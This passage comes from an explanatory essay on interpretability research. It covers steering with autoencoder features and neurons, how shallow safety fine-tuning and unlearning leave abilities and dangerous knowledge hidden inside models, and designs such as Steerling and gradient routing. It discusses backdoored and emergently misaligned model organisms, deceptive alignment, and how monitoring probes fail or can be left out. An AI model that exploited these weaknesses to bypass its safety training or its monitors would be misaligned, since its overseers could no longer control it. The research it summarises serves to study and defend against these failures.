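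However, selection closes only part of the gap. The best average in the table is 0.399 out of 2, so most answers still fail on at least one of the three questions or do poorly on several.

Wang and colleagues next tested whether readability predicted how much an autoencoder gained from selection, and found that it didn't (coefficient −0.069, interval −0.202 to 0.067). In their abstract, they describe this as the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishing. The test doesn't support a claim that broad, because it compared readability with the *percentage gain* in steering and not with the final steering score.

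The coefficient of −0.069 shows that readability does not help predict which autoencoders will benefit from selecting features this way, so developers have to measure the effect on the output directly. The coefficient is still compatible with the original weak association between readability and steering surviving selection. Suppose selection raises a readable autoencoder's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less readable one's from 0.10 to 0.20. Both gain 100%, but the readable autoencoder still steers twice as well.

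### Is prompting still better?

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, suggests that the trouble isn't specific to sparse autoencoders. It tested steering on tasks closer to real use, including instruction following, tool use and reasoning. In one test, the steered model had to write in lowercase, use only one sentence, avoid commas, finish with a question or end with the exact words "Hope this helps!". The researchers extracted the steering directions by comparing 1,014 questions with and without the instruction. They then gave the model different questions without the instruction, so steering alone had to supply the constraint.

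All three models followed instructions more successfully with prompting than with any reported steering method. Prompting also did better at follow-up, which measures whether the model's first decision leads to a successful next step. Judging methods by the first decision alone can favor the wrong one. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information or decline because no tool fitted. With a steering method called PCA, it chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% with prompting. But its follow-up score was only 16.25% with PCA, compared with 24.5% with prompting.

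This is more a problem for the practical value of steering than for the link between readability and control. Prompting requires no knowledge of a model's internals, so as long as it works better than steering, developers have little reason to look for readable features to steer with. The exceptions would be cases where prompts fail or users can override them. RealControlBench doesn't compare readable directions with unreadable ones, so it can't show whether better labels would have helped.

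### The claim that neurons are already readable

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model, and one possible reason it steers weakly is that the model doesn't use the directions it finds. An alternative is to study neurons, which are the units the model computes with and can be found without a second network. Each neuron computes a single number from an activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the activation that later layers receive. Like an autoencoder's feature, a neuron has an input side that determines when it fires and an output side that determines what it contributes.

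Most researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that he and others had misread this evidence. He had helped make the original case for superposition, but he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which both images contain.

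He attributes most of the apparent mixing in language models to "recursive generalisation", his term for a neuron spreading into related meanings as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think it detected two unrelated things.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much weak firing an auditor counts and on what qualifies as one job, and he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

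A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the new work valuable but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a somewhat fairer comparison. When Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. Since the model is the same, newer models can't explain most of the improvement. It could come from better tools or a looser standard, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

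Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he finds the work interesting but thinks several of the examples still have multiple meanings. He also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. This objection also matters for control, because a developer who switched off the pointed-object neuron would interfere with its harmless uses too.

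In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly address the complaint about loose standards by testing whether descriptions make correct predictions. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge with only the description could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text is rarely about anything close to the neuron's subject.

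In another, more demanding test, they switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back firing strengths that a judge had guessed from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement of this kind could repair, at least for the neuron's strong firings. A bad description would have left the damage in place, so the result connects the description to the model's behaviour more closely than an interpretability score does. But the test takes the neuron's output vector as given, and someone can predict when a neuron will fire without knowing what it will make the model write.

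### What a neuron adds

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap looked at how features affect a model's output in two posts for Anthropic's alignment blog in November 2026. In the first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does this both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the Gospel writer John. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

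This neuron fires on text about cybersecurity and scripture, which seem unrelated, but its effect on the model's output is easy to interpret. An interpretability score based only on which inputs activate a neuron could rate it poorly, even though it may be excellent for making the model write "John". This is perhaps the clearest example of why input-based readability is a weak guide to steering.

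The neuron is also easy to misuse for steering. Its value is always negative when it's active, so it adds a negative multiple of its output vector. A developer who added the vector with a positive sign would push the model away from "John".

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it allows a neuron to represent different things in different contexts.

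The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons both as detectors and as steering vectors. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose each neuron without labelled training examples, using three kinds of information: passages that make the neuron fire strongly, an automated description, and a readout of what its output vector contributes to the model's answer. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods.

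These results support the argument more than the autoencoder results do. Researchers picked parts of the model by reading what they do, and those parts worked as controls without any training. This is strong evidence that reading can identify good controls, but it doesn't show that the most readable neurons steer best, since Shone and Dunlap didn't set out to rank neurons by readability and compare their effects. They also used neurons to investigate what fine-tuning and unlearning change inside a model, which raises the separate question of what people can still read after training.

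### Which label predicts an effect?

Features that explain a model's inputs sometimes also control its outputs, but neither the weak association Wang and colleagues found nor the "John" neuron gives much reason to assume that they will. Labeling features by the words they promote, as well as by the text that activates them, helps but doesn't always show whether a feature controls the output.

Interpretability researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking labels. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when set to a negative value. For a prompt asking the colour of a sapphire, three candidate features all seemed related to blue, judging by the words they promoted most. One of them turned out not to be specific to blue, either in the text that activated it or in its effects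 on later parts of the model. A label based on output words would have suggested all three, and the researchers needed a different piece of further evidence for each feature to tell them apart.

The researchers chose these ten groups because their labels were confusing, so the sample is too small and selective to show how often labels mislead in general. But it does show that a feature's "output" can mean either its direct effect on the probability of the word "blue" or its influence on later layers that determine the answer. Only the direct effect is easy to read off the feature's output vector.

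Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a deeper problem with giving any direction a single label. He trained one steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths he applies, so no description of the direction alone can fully account for what it does. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task but, when added together, steer towards a third, unrelated one.

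Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they show what is possible, not what is typical. Most of the directions that researchers steer with may have much more predictable effects. But a developer can't tell from the label which kind they have, and a feature tested at one strength could do something quite different at another. Hewitt advises expecting models to respond to interventions in complicated ways and relying on strong evaluations. Following this advice would mean testing even a convincingly labeled feature under the conditions in which the developer plans to use it, including the same strength, kind of prompt and any other steering.

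## What safety fine-tuning and unlearning leave inside a model

Most of what stops a chatbot from helping with a dangerous request comes from post-training. Research since 2023 supports the argument that this training changes too little inside a model to make it harder to interpret. But training that changes so little may also leave the model's dangerous abilities intact.

### A wrapper around an old ability

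In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) considered three ways fine-tuning might stop a model from doing something its developers don't want. It may delete the ability, strengthen another ability that the model then uses instead, or leave the ability in place and add a small transformation on top, such as a negation. They call this last possibility a wrapper.

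All three look the same from outside, and it's hard to know exactly which abilities a large language model had to begin with. So Jain and colleagues worked mainly with small models whose abilities they knew. They built some with Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models). They trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, and checked their conclusions on language models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories.

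In one task, they compiled a model that counts how often one letter appears in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count another letter. Call the letters a and b. In the fine-tuning data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, q. This left a lazy solution open to the model: keep counting a's and add q. With q = 2, it works like this:

| String | Correct answer | Answer from the lazy solution | Old count, still present inside |
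|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a's and 5 b's, as in the training data | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 a's and 4 b's | 4 | 5 | 3 |

On strings like the training data, the model seems to have learned to count b's. The second row shows that it hasn't.

Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually added a wrapper around a model's existing abilities and rarely altered the abilities themselves. The wrappers were often confined to a few weights or neurons, and a simple linear probe could still retrieve the answers the original model would have given.

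They also distinguish abilities that solve the new task from abilities that only appear to. Recognising sentiment is "strongly relevant" to continuing a film review in the same spirit, while spotting words such as "not" is "weakly relevant", because "definitely not bad" is praise. When only a weakly relevant ability was available, they could often locate the wrapper in particular neurons or layers in the second half of the model. Safety training could also wrap a weakly relevant ability, such as spotting alarming words. A model that refuses whenever a request contains such words will refuse some harmless requests and miss some politely worded harmful ones.

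This is encouraging for interpretability, but less so than it first appears, because the paper defines a model as having an ability if a linear readout at *some* layer gives the right output. By definition, then, a linear probe at some layer can find any ability that survived fine-tuning. That probe may have to be refitted or moved to another layer, so a monitor fitted before fine-tuning may no longer work. Of Fel and colleagues' five levels, the definition covers refitted linear probes and probes at other layers, but not the original probe.

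The study also covers only fine-tuning on small datasets, with learning rates often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average. Such training is more likely to make small changes, so longer or more forceful post-training might do more than add a wrapper.

### Toxicity and the first few words

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) soon reported a similar result for a model of natural language. It studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes GPT-2 medium, an early language model, less toxic. DPO shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. The paper found that the model kept the abilities behind toxic text but learned to bypass them.

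When a model bypasses the parts that produce toxic text, someone who examines its weights can still find them. But its activations will show those parts becoming inactive, which might lead an observer to conclude that the model no longer has them, because activations show what the model is doing and not what it could do.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama-2, two families of open models whose safety training they considered closest to that of leading commercial systems. They found that safety training had most of its effect on the first few tokens of an answer.

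A short calculation shows how so small a change can look so effective. A model gives a harmful answer if it opens in a compliant way and then carries on:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

Suppose the base model opens compliantly 80% of the time and, after a compliant opening, continues harmfully 90% of the time. It then gives a harmful answer 72% of the time. If safety training cuts compliant openings to 1% but doesn't change how the model continues after one, the model gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time, 80 times less often than before.

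Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training would be harder to circumvent if later fine-tuning preserved the model's probabilities for those early tokens, and they designed a training loss to do this. They also note that depth in tokens may be only one kind of depth. A change in the first few tokens of the output could come from a small adjustment in one late layer or from large changes throughout the network. The paper therefore doesn't show that safety training barely changes the internals, though people often cite it as if it did. It shows where in the answer the control acts, and researchers would have to measure inside the model to find out whether the internals stay readable.

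### Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

More recent work has made that kind of comparison, though mostly with fine-tuning that makes models worse. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in narrow subjects. When they asked a version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The original model had suggested freelancing and selling valuables. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow subject to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment.

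The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features that became more active in the misaligned versions, and found a set they named "misaligned persona" features. Strengthening the most influential one made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. According to OpenAI, the model had learned the pattern from data that describes bad behaviour. Emergent misalignment also occurred in models without safety training, so safety training can't have created the problem. Training a misaligned model on correct information pushed it back towards good behaviour.

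On this account, the fine-tuning strengthened a feature the model already had. Researchers could see the change because they could compare that feature in both versions of the model. However, a dictionary of features can only reveal changes in the features it contains, so this method could have missed a new concept if fine-tuning had also created one.

Neurons partly avoid this problem, because they are the model's own units and keep their places in the network during fine-tuning. In the first case study of their November 2026 post, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. They used model organisms, models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. Some had a backdoor and behaved badly only when a trigger appeared. Others had emergent misalignment, or had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, which means learning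 it from training data that seems unrelated to it.

They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They used this to build auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights, and report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. A neuron's description is therefore likely to stay useful after fine-tuning, which the argument requires. But each model organism has one deliberate flaw, whereas a company's full post-training of an ordinary chat model changes many behaviours at once and may involve far more data.

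*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested whether the activations of safety-trained chat models still distinguish harmful from harmless text partway through an answer. It inserted the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of answers, then trained linear probes on the activations at those tokens. The probes separated harmful answers from harmless ones well, and the separation improved as the answers got longer. The signal was much weaker at the last token of the answer itself and at ordinary tokens such as a line break.

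So a model can write a harmful answer while its activations clearly encode that the answer is harmful. This is probably the best evidence that shallow safety training leaves useful information behind, because the harmfulness can still be read from the activations even when the training has failed to control the output. The result depends on which tokens are probed, though, and an observer who probed only the text of the answer might have concluded that the information wasn't there.

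We also can't tell from a good probe score on a safety-trained model how readable the same distinction was before training. Safety training may even have made it easier to read at the assistant markers, since the model begins its refusals there.

Even if the underlying mechanisms survive, the directions that a probe depends on can move, as they did in the continued-training experiment described earlier. The research on wrappers and reuse makes it more likely that someone can build a working monitor after safety training, but the old monitor still needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

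### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning techniques are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities. If the knowledge is still inside the model afterwards, unlearning has failed, however well the model behaves.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) introduced the field's standard test for unlearning. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build or use a weapon. An unlearning method does well if it lowers the model's score on these questions towards chance while largely preserving its general performance. The paper also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that works by controlling the model's internal representations.

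In the second case study of their post, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been through unlearning for the cybersecurity part of the test. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the study covered 23 models and 1,987 questions. On the standard test, the models appeared to have forgotten the material. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions the original model had got right.

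The unlearning methods that scored best on the standard test worked rather like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on that text but stayed weak on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the model's calculation of the answer.

In a toy version, an activation has two numbers that matter for a yes-or-no question. The first is +1 if the answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The second comes from a neuron and is +0.1 or −0.1, for reasons unrelated to the answer. The last layer adds the two and outputs yes if the total is positive. The output is always right because 0.1 is too small to change the sign.

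Now suppose unlearning makes the neuron fire 50 times more strongly on cybersecurity text, so the second number becomes +5 or −5. The total is 6, −4, 4 or −6, and its sign depends entirely on the neuron, so the model is right half the time, as if guessing. The first number hasn't changed, so a probe that reads it still finds the correct answer every time. On questions about cooking, the neuron contributes 0.1 as before, and the model performs normally.

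Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, failed differently, as did three methods called NPO, SimNPO and TAR. According to Infobae, models trained with these methods seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the end. The damage also spreads to text unrelated to cybersecurity. An observer would learn more from these models' middle layers than from their final ones, much as Fel and colleagues found with probes at different layers of their bird classifier.

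*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found a similar result in simpler networks. It traced individual logical clauses through a network's neurons, which made it possible to check directly what erasing a concept had done to the weights. Some knowledge of the concept remained after erasure.

The way models store facts may explain why hiding a fact is so much easier than removing it. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is spread out but still readable. Removing it thoroughly would mean changing many neurons that also store related, harmless knowledge, and a method that spoils only the final answer avoids damaging that knowledge.

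The standard test for unlearning rewards the wrong method because it also requires a model's general performance to hold up. Shone and Dunlap suggest that a technique that erased dangerous knowledge, along with some of the harmless knowledge connected to it, might do worse on this test than one that only keeps the model from giving the answer.

The figure "14 of 23" counts models, not methods, and several models may share a method. A model qualifies if it still ranks the right answer first for just over half of the relevant questions, and failing to qualify doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The study didn't test whether any of these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The models were public research versions, not Anthropic's products.

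The count also didn't require looking inside the models, since answer probabilities are part of a model's output. A more sensitive behavioural test was enough to show that the knowledge was still there. Studying the neurons explained how each group of methods hid it. This is useful because a developer who knows that a method works by injecting noise can stop treating a low score as evidence of forgetting. But the explanation doesn't show that only interpretability could have caught the problem.

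A trade-off between controllability and interpretability would require knowledge to remain in use while becoming unreadable inside the model. If unlearning really deletes a fact, a probe that finds nothing is correct, and the model is no less interpretable. In these experiments, the knowledge became harder to detect with the usual behavioural test but remained detectable by other means. Some of the changes that hid it would be easy to notice by comparing the model with the original, such as a neuron firing 100 times more strongly than before.

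### The objection that shallow control is weak control

Someone who believes that controllability and interpretability trade off can accept all of this evidence and argue that models stay readable only as long as the control over them is weak. On this view, wrappers, early refusals and jammed answers leave the internals readable because they change so little of the model, which also makes them unreliable. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer can accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model for a task that seems unrelated to safety. Barez and colleagues say that safety measures based on behaviour, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, aren't robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals.

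This objection defeats the argument in its usual form. A model's staying readable under weak control is little evidence that it would stay readable under strong control. Evidence against the trade-off has to come from models under stronger control.

Stronger control of this kind seems possible. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with Staged-Competence, a method that trains a model on safety examples in stages. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers, up to position 128. Total suppression was about three times larger with the staged method in all three models tested. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also became more resistant to attacks that get past the opening of an answer.

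This reduces the second probability in the earlier calculation as well as the first. If the staged method lowers the chance of a harmful continuation from 90% to 10%, a model that has begun a harmful answer will usually abandon it.

But suppression is measured from a model's outputs, so these results don't show whether the deeper training left the internals as readable as before. Researchers could test this directly by comparing a base model, a version trained with standard DPO and a version trained in stages. They would fit a probe for harmful text on the base model, run it unchanged on the other two, and then refit it on each. If the refitted probe did equally well on both trained versions, the deeper training would not have made the model harder to monitor with a probe than standard DPO did. If it did worse on the staged version, that would support the view that there is a trade-off between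 control and interpretability.

There is some reason to expect the refitted probe to work. A safety-trained model has to suppress harmful text and leave harmless text alone. If a harmful and a harmless text produced identical activations at every layer, the model would treat them the same way. Selective control therefore requires some internal difference between the two, however deep the training goes. A model that still resists 80 tokens into an answer must have that difference at that point.

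This argument doesn't guarantee that the difference will lie along one direction, or at a layer that researchers would think to examine. As the experiment with repeated deletions showed, a network can keep nearly all of a concept in a form that linear probes can't read. The argument also applies only to distinctions that the controlled behaviour depends on, so it doesn't guarantee, for example, that a developer could find out *why* a model complies with its training. Still, it gives a reason why strong control and readability could go together even if the training isn't shallow.

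Readable internals can partly make up for the weakness of shallow training. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that activations at an inserted assistant marker reveal a harmful answer in progress, so a developer can run a probe there and stop the answer. Safeguards that are weak with training alone may not be weak once this probe is added. This works only where the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads open weights can leave the probe out, so shallow training is a much bigger problem for open models.

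Dangerous knowledge is a harder case, because detecting it with a probe doesn't remove it. Shone and Dunlap doubt that unlearning can ever completely remove cybersecurity knowledge from a trained model if that knowledge wasn't in the material targeted for removal. Infobae reports that they suggest separating dangerous information from everything else during training.

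## Models built with named or separable parts

Keeping dangerous information separate is one example of a broader approach, in which developers decide during training where a model will store something. Some designs name parts of the model, such as "state elections", so that people can watch and adjust them. Others only confine an ability to parts that people can remove. If designs built for control are easier to inspect, a part's name should match what the part does, and the model shouldn't do the same work unnoticed elsewhere.

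### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, so that people can trace its predictions to named concepts and then adjust those concepts. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in blanks instead of always predicting the next word. During training, a mask token replaces some of the text and the model has to reconstruct it. The concept layer comes at the end of the network, just before the model chooses its words:

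1. The transformer turns the text into an activation h at each position, as in an ordinary model.
2. A small network gives each of 33,732 known concepts a strength between 0 and 1. Each concept has its own direction, and the layer adds up these directions, weighted by strength, to get k̂.
3. A second network does the same for about 101,000 unknown concepts, which have no labels and which the model discovers for itself. Their sum is û.
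4. The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is whatever the concepts have missed.
5. The output layer scores each possible token y, using that token's weights W_y:

score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

This decomposition splits every score exactly into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. However, the three parts add up to the original activation by definition, so the split would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. If the activation is (3, 4) and the concepts contribute (1, 0), the residual is (2, 4), whatever the concepts are. The paper warns that a decomposition in which the residual contributes most would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

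Training therefore has to make the concepts meaningful. It rewards the model for detecting the known concepts in labelled passages. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word, so training combines the concept's strengths at the individual tokens into a probability for the whole passage. If two tokens have strengths of 0.5 and 0.8, the chance that at least one expresses the concept is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.9. Training also randomly drops some of the residual, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily, and penalises overlap between the known and unknown concepts.

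### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs automated the labelling because people could not write 33,732 labels and apply them to more than a trillion tokens by hand. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, Guide Labs grouped the roughly 14 million different tags into concepts, and a language model named each group. A classifier then labelled about 11 billion passages of training data.

To check the names, nine people looked at lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given label. In 55% of their ratings they judged that the list showed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that it was incoherent. In a second test, on 34 concepts, people rated from 1 to 5 how well names fitted the words, without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72.

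The names therefore describe the labelled passages quite well. But neither test involved Steerling's own activations, so neither shows that the concept called "state elections" does in the model what its name suggests. A separate measure partly fills this gap. A language model rates how well a concept's label matches the tokens that the concept's direction promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, although the training never directly rewards this match. That is encouraging, because the "John" neuron showed that a description of a part's inputs can be a poor predictor of its effect on the output.

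The names also describe the world much more than the model's conduct. About 33,600 describe content, while roughly 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups and only 8 relate to alignment. A concept that detects passages *about* deception wouldn't necessarily activate when the model deceives someone.

### Tracing one output

Suppose someone asks Steerling how a city counts ranked-choice ballots, and its answer includes the word "eliminated". Here is an invented breakdown of that word's score.

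| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Known concept: ranked-choice ballot counting | 2.4 |
| Known concept: state elections | 1.1 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 |

Steerling adds up such contributions over all the tokens in the passage to find the concepts behind it. The paper's summary measure, concept contribution, is the share of the score that doesn't come from the residual. In this example it is 4.5/5, or 90%. The real model averaged 87.6% before instruction tuning. But the measure counts known and unknown concepts together. If the known concepts in the example had supplied 1.0 and the unknown ones 3.5, concept contribution would still be 90%, even though most of it would come from concepts without names.

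Steerling uses integrated gradients to trace the word to the prompt. This method starts with a mask in place of a prompt token, gradually changes it into the real token, and adds up the estimated effect on the score along the way. "Ranked-choice" would presumably have a large positive effect. The mask is a natural starting point for Steerling because masks appear throughout its training. Ordinary language models have no such starting point because they never learn a representation of a missing word.

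Finally, Steerling searches for training passages that resemble its output. A learned conversion turns its activations into the format of a searchable index, and the search returns the closest passages, perhaps an explanation of instant-runoff voting. The search doesn't show that these passages influenced the output. Guide Labs explicitly doesn't claim that removing them would change the answer, so a developer trying to find which data caused an unwanted behavior would still need another method.

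### Steering with a named concept

To steer Steerling towards a concept, developers add the concept's direction to the activations at every masked position, starting at a chosen layer. The strength depends on the concept, because some directions affect the output more than others:

strength = target effect / largest effect of one unit on any token's score

If the target is 6 and one unit of the direction raises the score of the token it promotes most by 2, the strength is 3. Suppressing a concept is harder, because subtracting the direction's effect from all token scores also raises the scores of tokens that the direction lowers. For the concept "academic and commercial publishing", this promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs therefore subtracts the effect only from tokens that the concept would have promoted.

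The paper tested steering towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. A judge rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality, and the combined score was the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
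| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Developers couldn't reliably steer the pretrained model, even though it had a layer of named concepts. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly developers pushed them. Guide Labs attributes this to pretraining, which never included injected concepts, so the model's later layers weren't trained to respond to them sensibly.

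The further training included short phases in which developers injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating it in the concept layer and for choosing words that express it. In a smaller experiment, adding these phases to an otherwise identical run raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and hardly changed benchmark results. This suggests that giving a concept a readable label doesn't automatically let developers steer the model with it, but that they can train for this separately with little loss of performance. Even so, steering the final model works only about as well as prompting the pretrained model.

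### Sixteen numbers as both readout and switch

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, added flags to an existing model, Phi-3-Mini, that serve both to read the model and to control it. The model's activations contain 3,072 numbers, and they reserved 16 of these as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They first wrote the correct flags into every layer so the model could learn to use them. They then stopped writing the flags and penalised the model whenever the flags it produced were wrong.

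The flags could then be used to control what the model wrote. When asked for a funny story with "animals" on and "dogs" off, the model wrote about an owl and a squirrel. When asked for its favourite animal with "animals" off and "programming" on, it said it found recursion fascinating. Ye and Cui give examples of this control but no success rate, so it's hard to tell how often it fails.

The researchers had expected the model to fill in the flags and keep using its own representations in the other 3,056 numbers. To check whether it had kept those representations, they trained probes on the original model and on those 3,056 numbers in the modified model.

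| Concept | Original model | Modified model, without the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of all five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Ye and Cui attribute this to efficiency. An activation has limited room, so once a flag reliably supplies a concept, a second copy takes up space the model could use for something else. Training gradually removes the copy, and later layers come to rely on the flag. Ye and Cui argue that compact storage makes representations both readable and controllable, because a compactly stored concept is easy to find and to change.

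The results fit this account but don't establish it. Ye and Cui had no comparison model trained on the same texts without flags, so fine-tuning itself may have caused part of the drop. The small change for finance makes this less likely, but the training texts weren't designed around finance. Ye and Cui also stress that nothing required the model to use the flags. That is slightly overstated, because during the first stage the model could read from the flags what the text would need instead of working it out, and ordinary language training rewards using such hints.

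A flag that the model depends on gives a monitor better evidence than an ordinary probe, which may detect information that the model ignores. But the same change made the concepts harder to read from the model's other numbers, so a monitor that relied on those could get worse. Some information also remained outside the flags, since probes could still detect programming 93.2% of the time without them. If developers later penalised a flag directly, the model could use that information to rebuild the concept elsewhere, as in the worked example with two axes.

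### Information that leaks around the names

Steerling has a subtler version of this problem. A concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its measured effect on the output would then be correct, but its name would describe it incompletely. To discourage such leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept strengths with the correct ones during pretraining, so that the strengths could carry less extra information.

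Information can also leak the other way, from named concepts into unnamed ones. Steerling's measure of this overlap stayed low through most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third, as training masked more of the text and relied less on correct labels. Further training with a revised penalty reduced the overlap from 1.907 to 1.546, but instruction tuning reportedly increased it again. A developer who checked only once, halfway through pretraining, would have overestimated how well the model keeps named and unnamed concepts separate.

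The measure also detects only linear overlap. Guide Labs argues that only linear separation matters for dividing up a score, because the output layer is linear. That's reasonable, but it doesn't show that the unnamed concepts contain no information about the named ones. Testing that would require nonlinear probes on û and ε. In Fel and colleagues' simulation, nonlinear probes recovered a concept after linear ones had failed.

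### Confining an ability to removable parts

Gradient routing separates parts of a model by the data that trains them, without naming individual concepts. Ordinarily, every training example can change every weight in a model. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masks that depend on the example and block its training signal from some parts of the network. For example, developers can use these masks to restrict updates from virology texts to a chosen region, and later delete that region.

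*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the original masks let some weights outside the region learn from the restricted text, because they blocked the training signal only at the activations. On that text, the newer method calculates the whole training signal as usual and then cancels the updates to every weight outside the region. On ordinary text, it switches the region off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.

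In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several abilities at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer next to a large shared core. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, a virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core only half the time. Developers can then give a trusted virologist the full model and everyone else a version without the virology module.

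Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to measure how much of a capability remains after its module is removed. If the reduced model predicts virology texts as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training, it scores 0.6. The score won't fall to zero, because learning English helps a model predict any text, so the fair comparison is with a model that never saw the restricted material. In an experiment on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one removed topic and a model trained without that topic scored 0.65, so by this measure nothing had leaked into the rest of GRAM.

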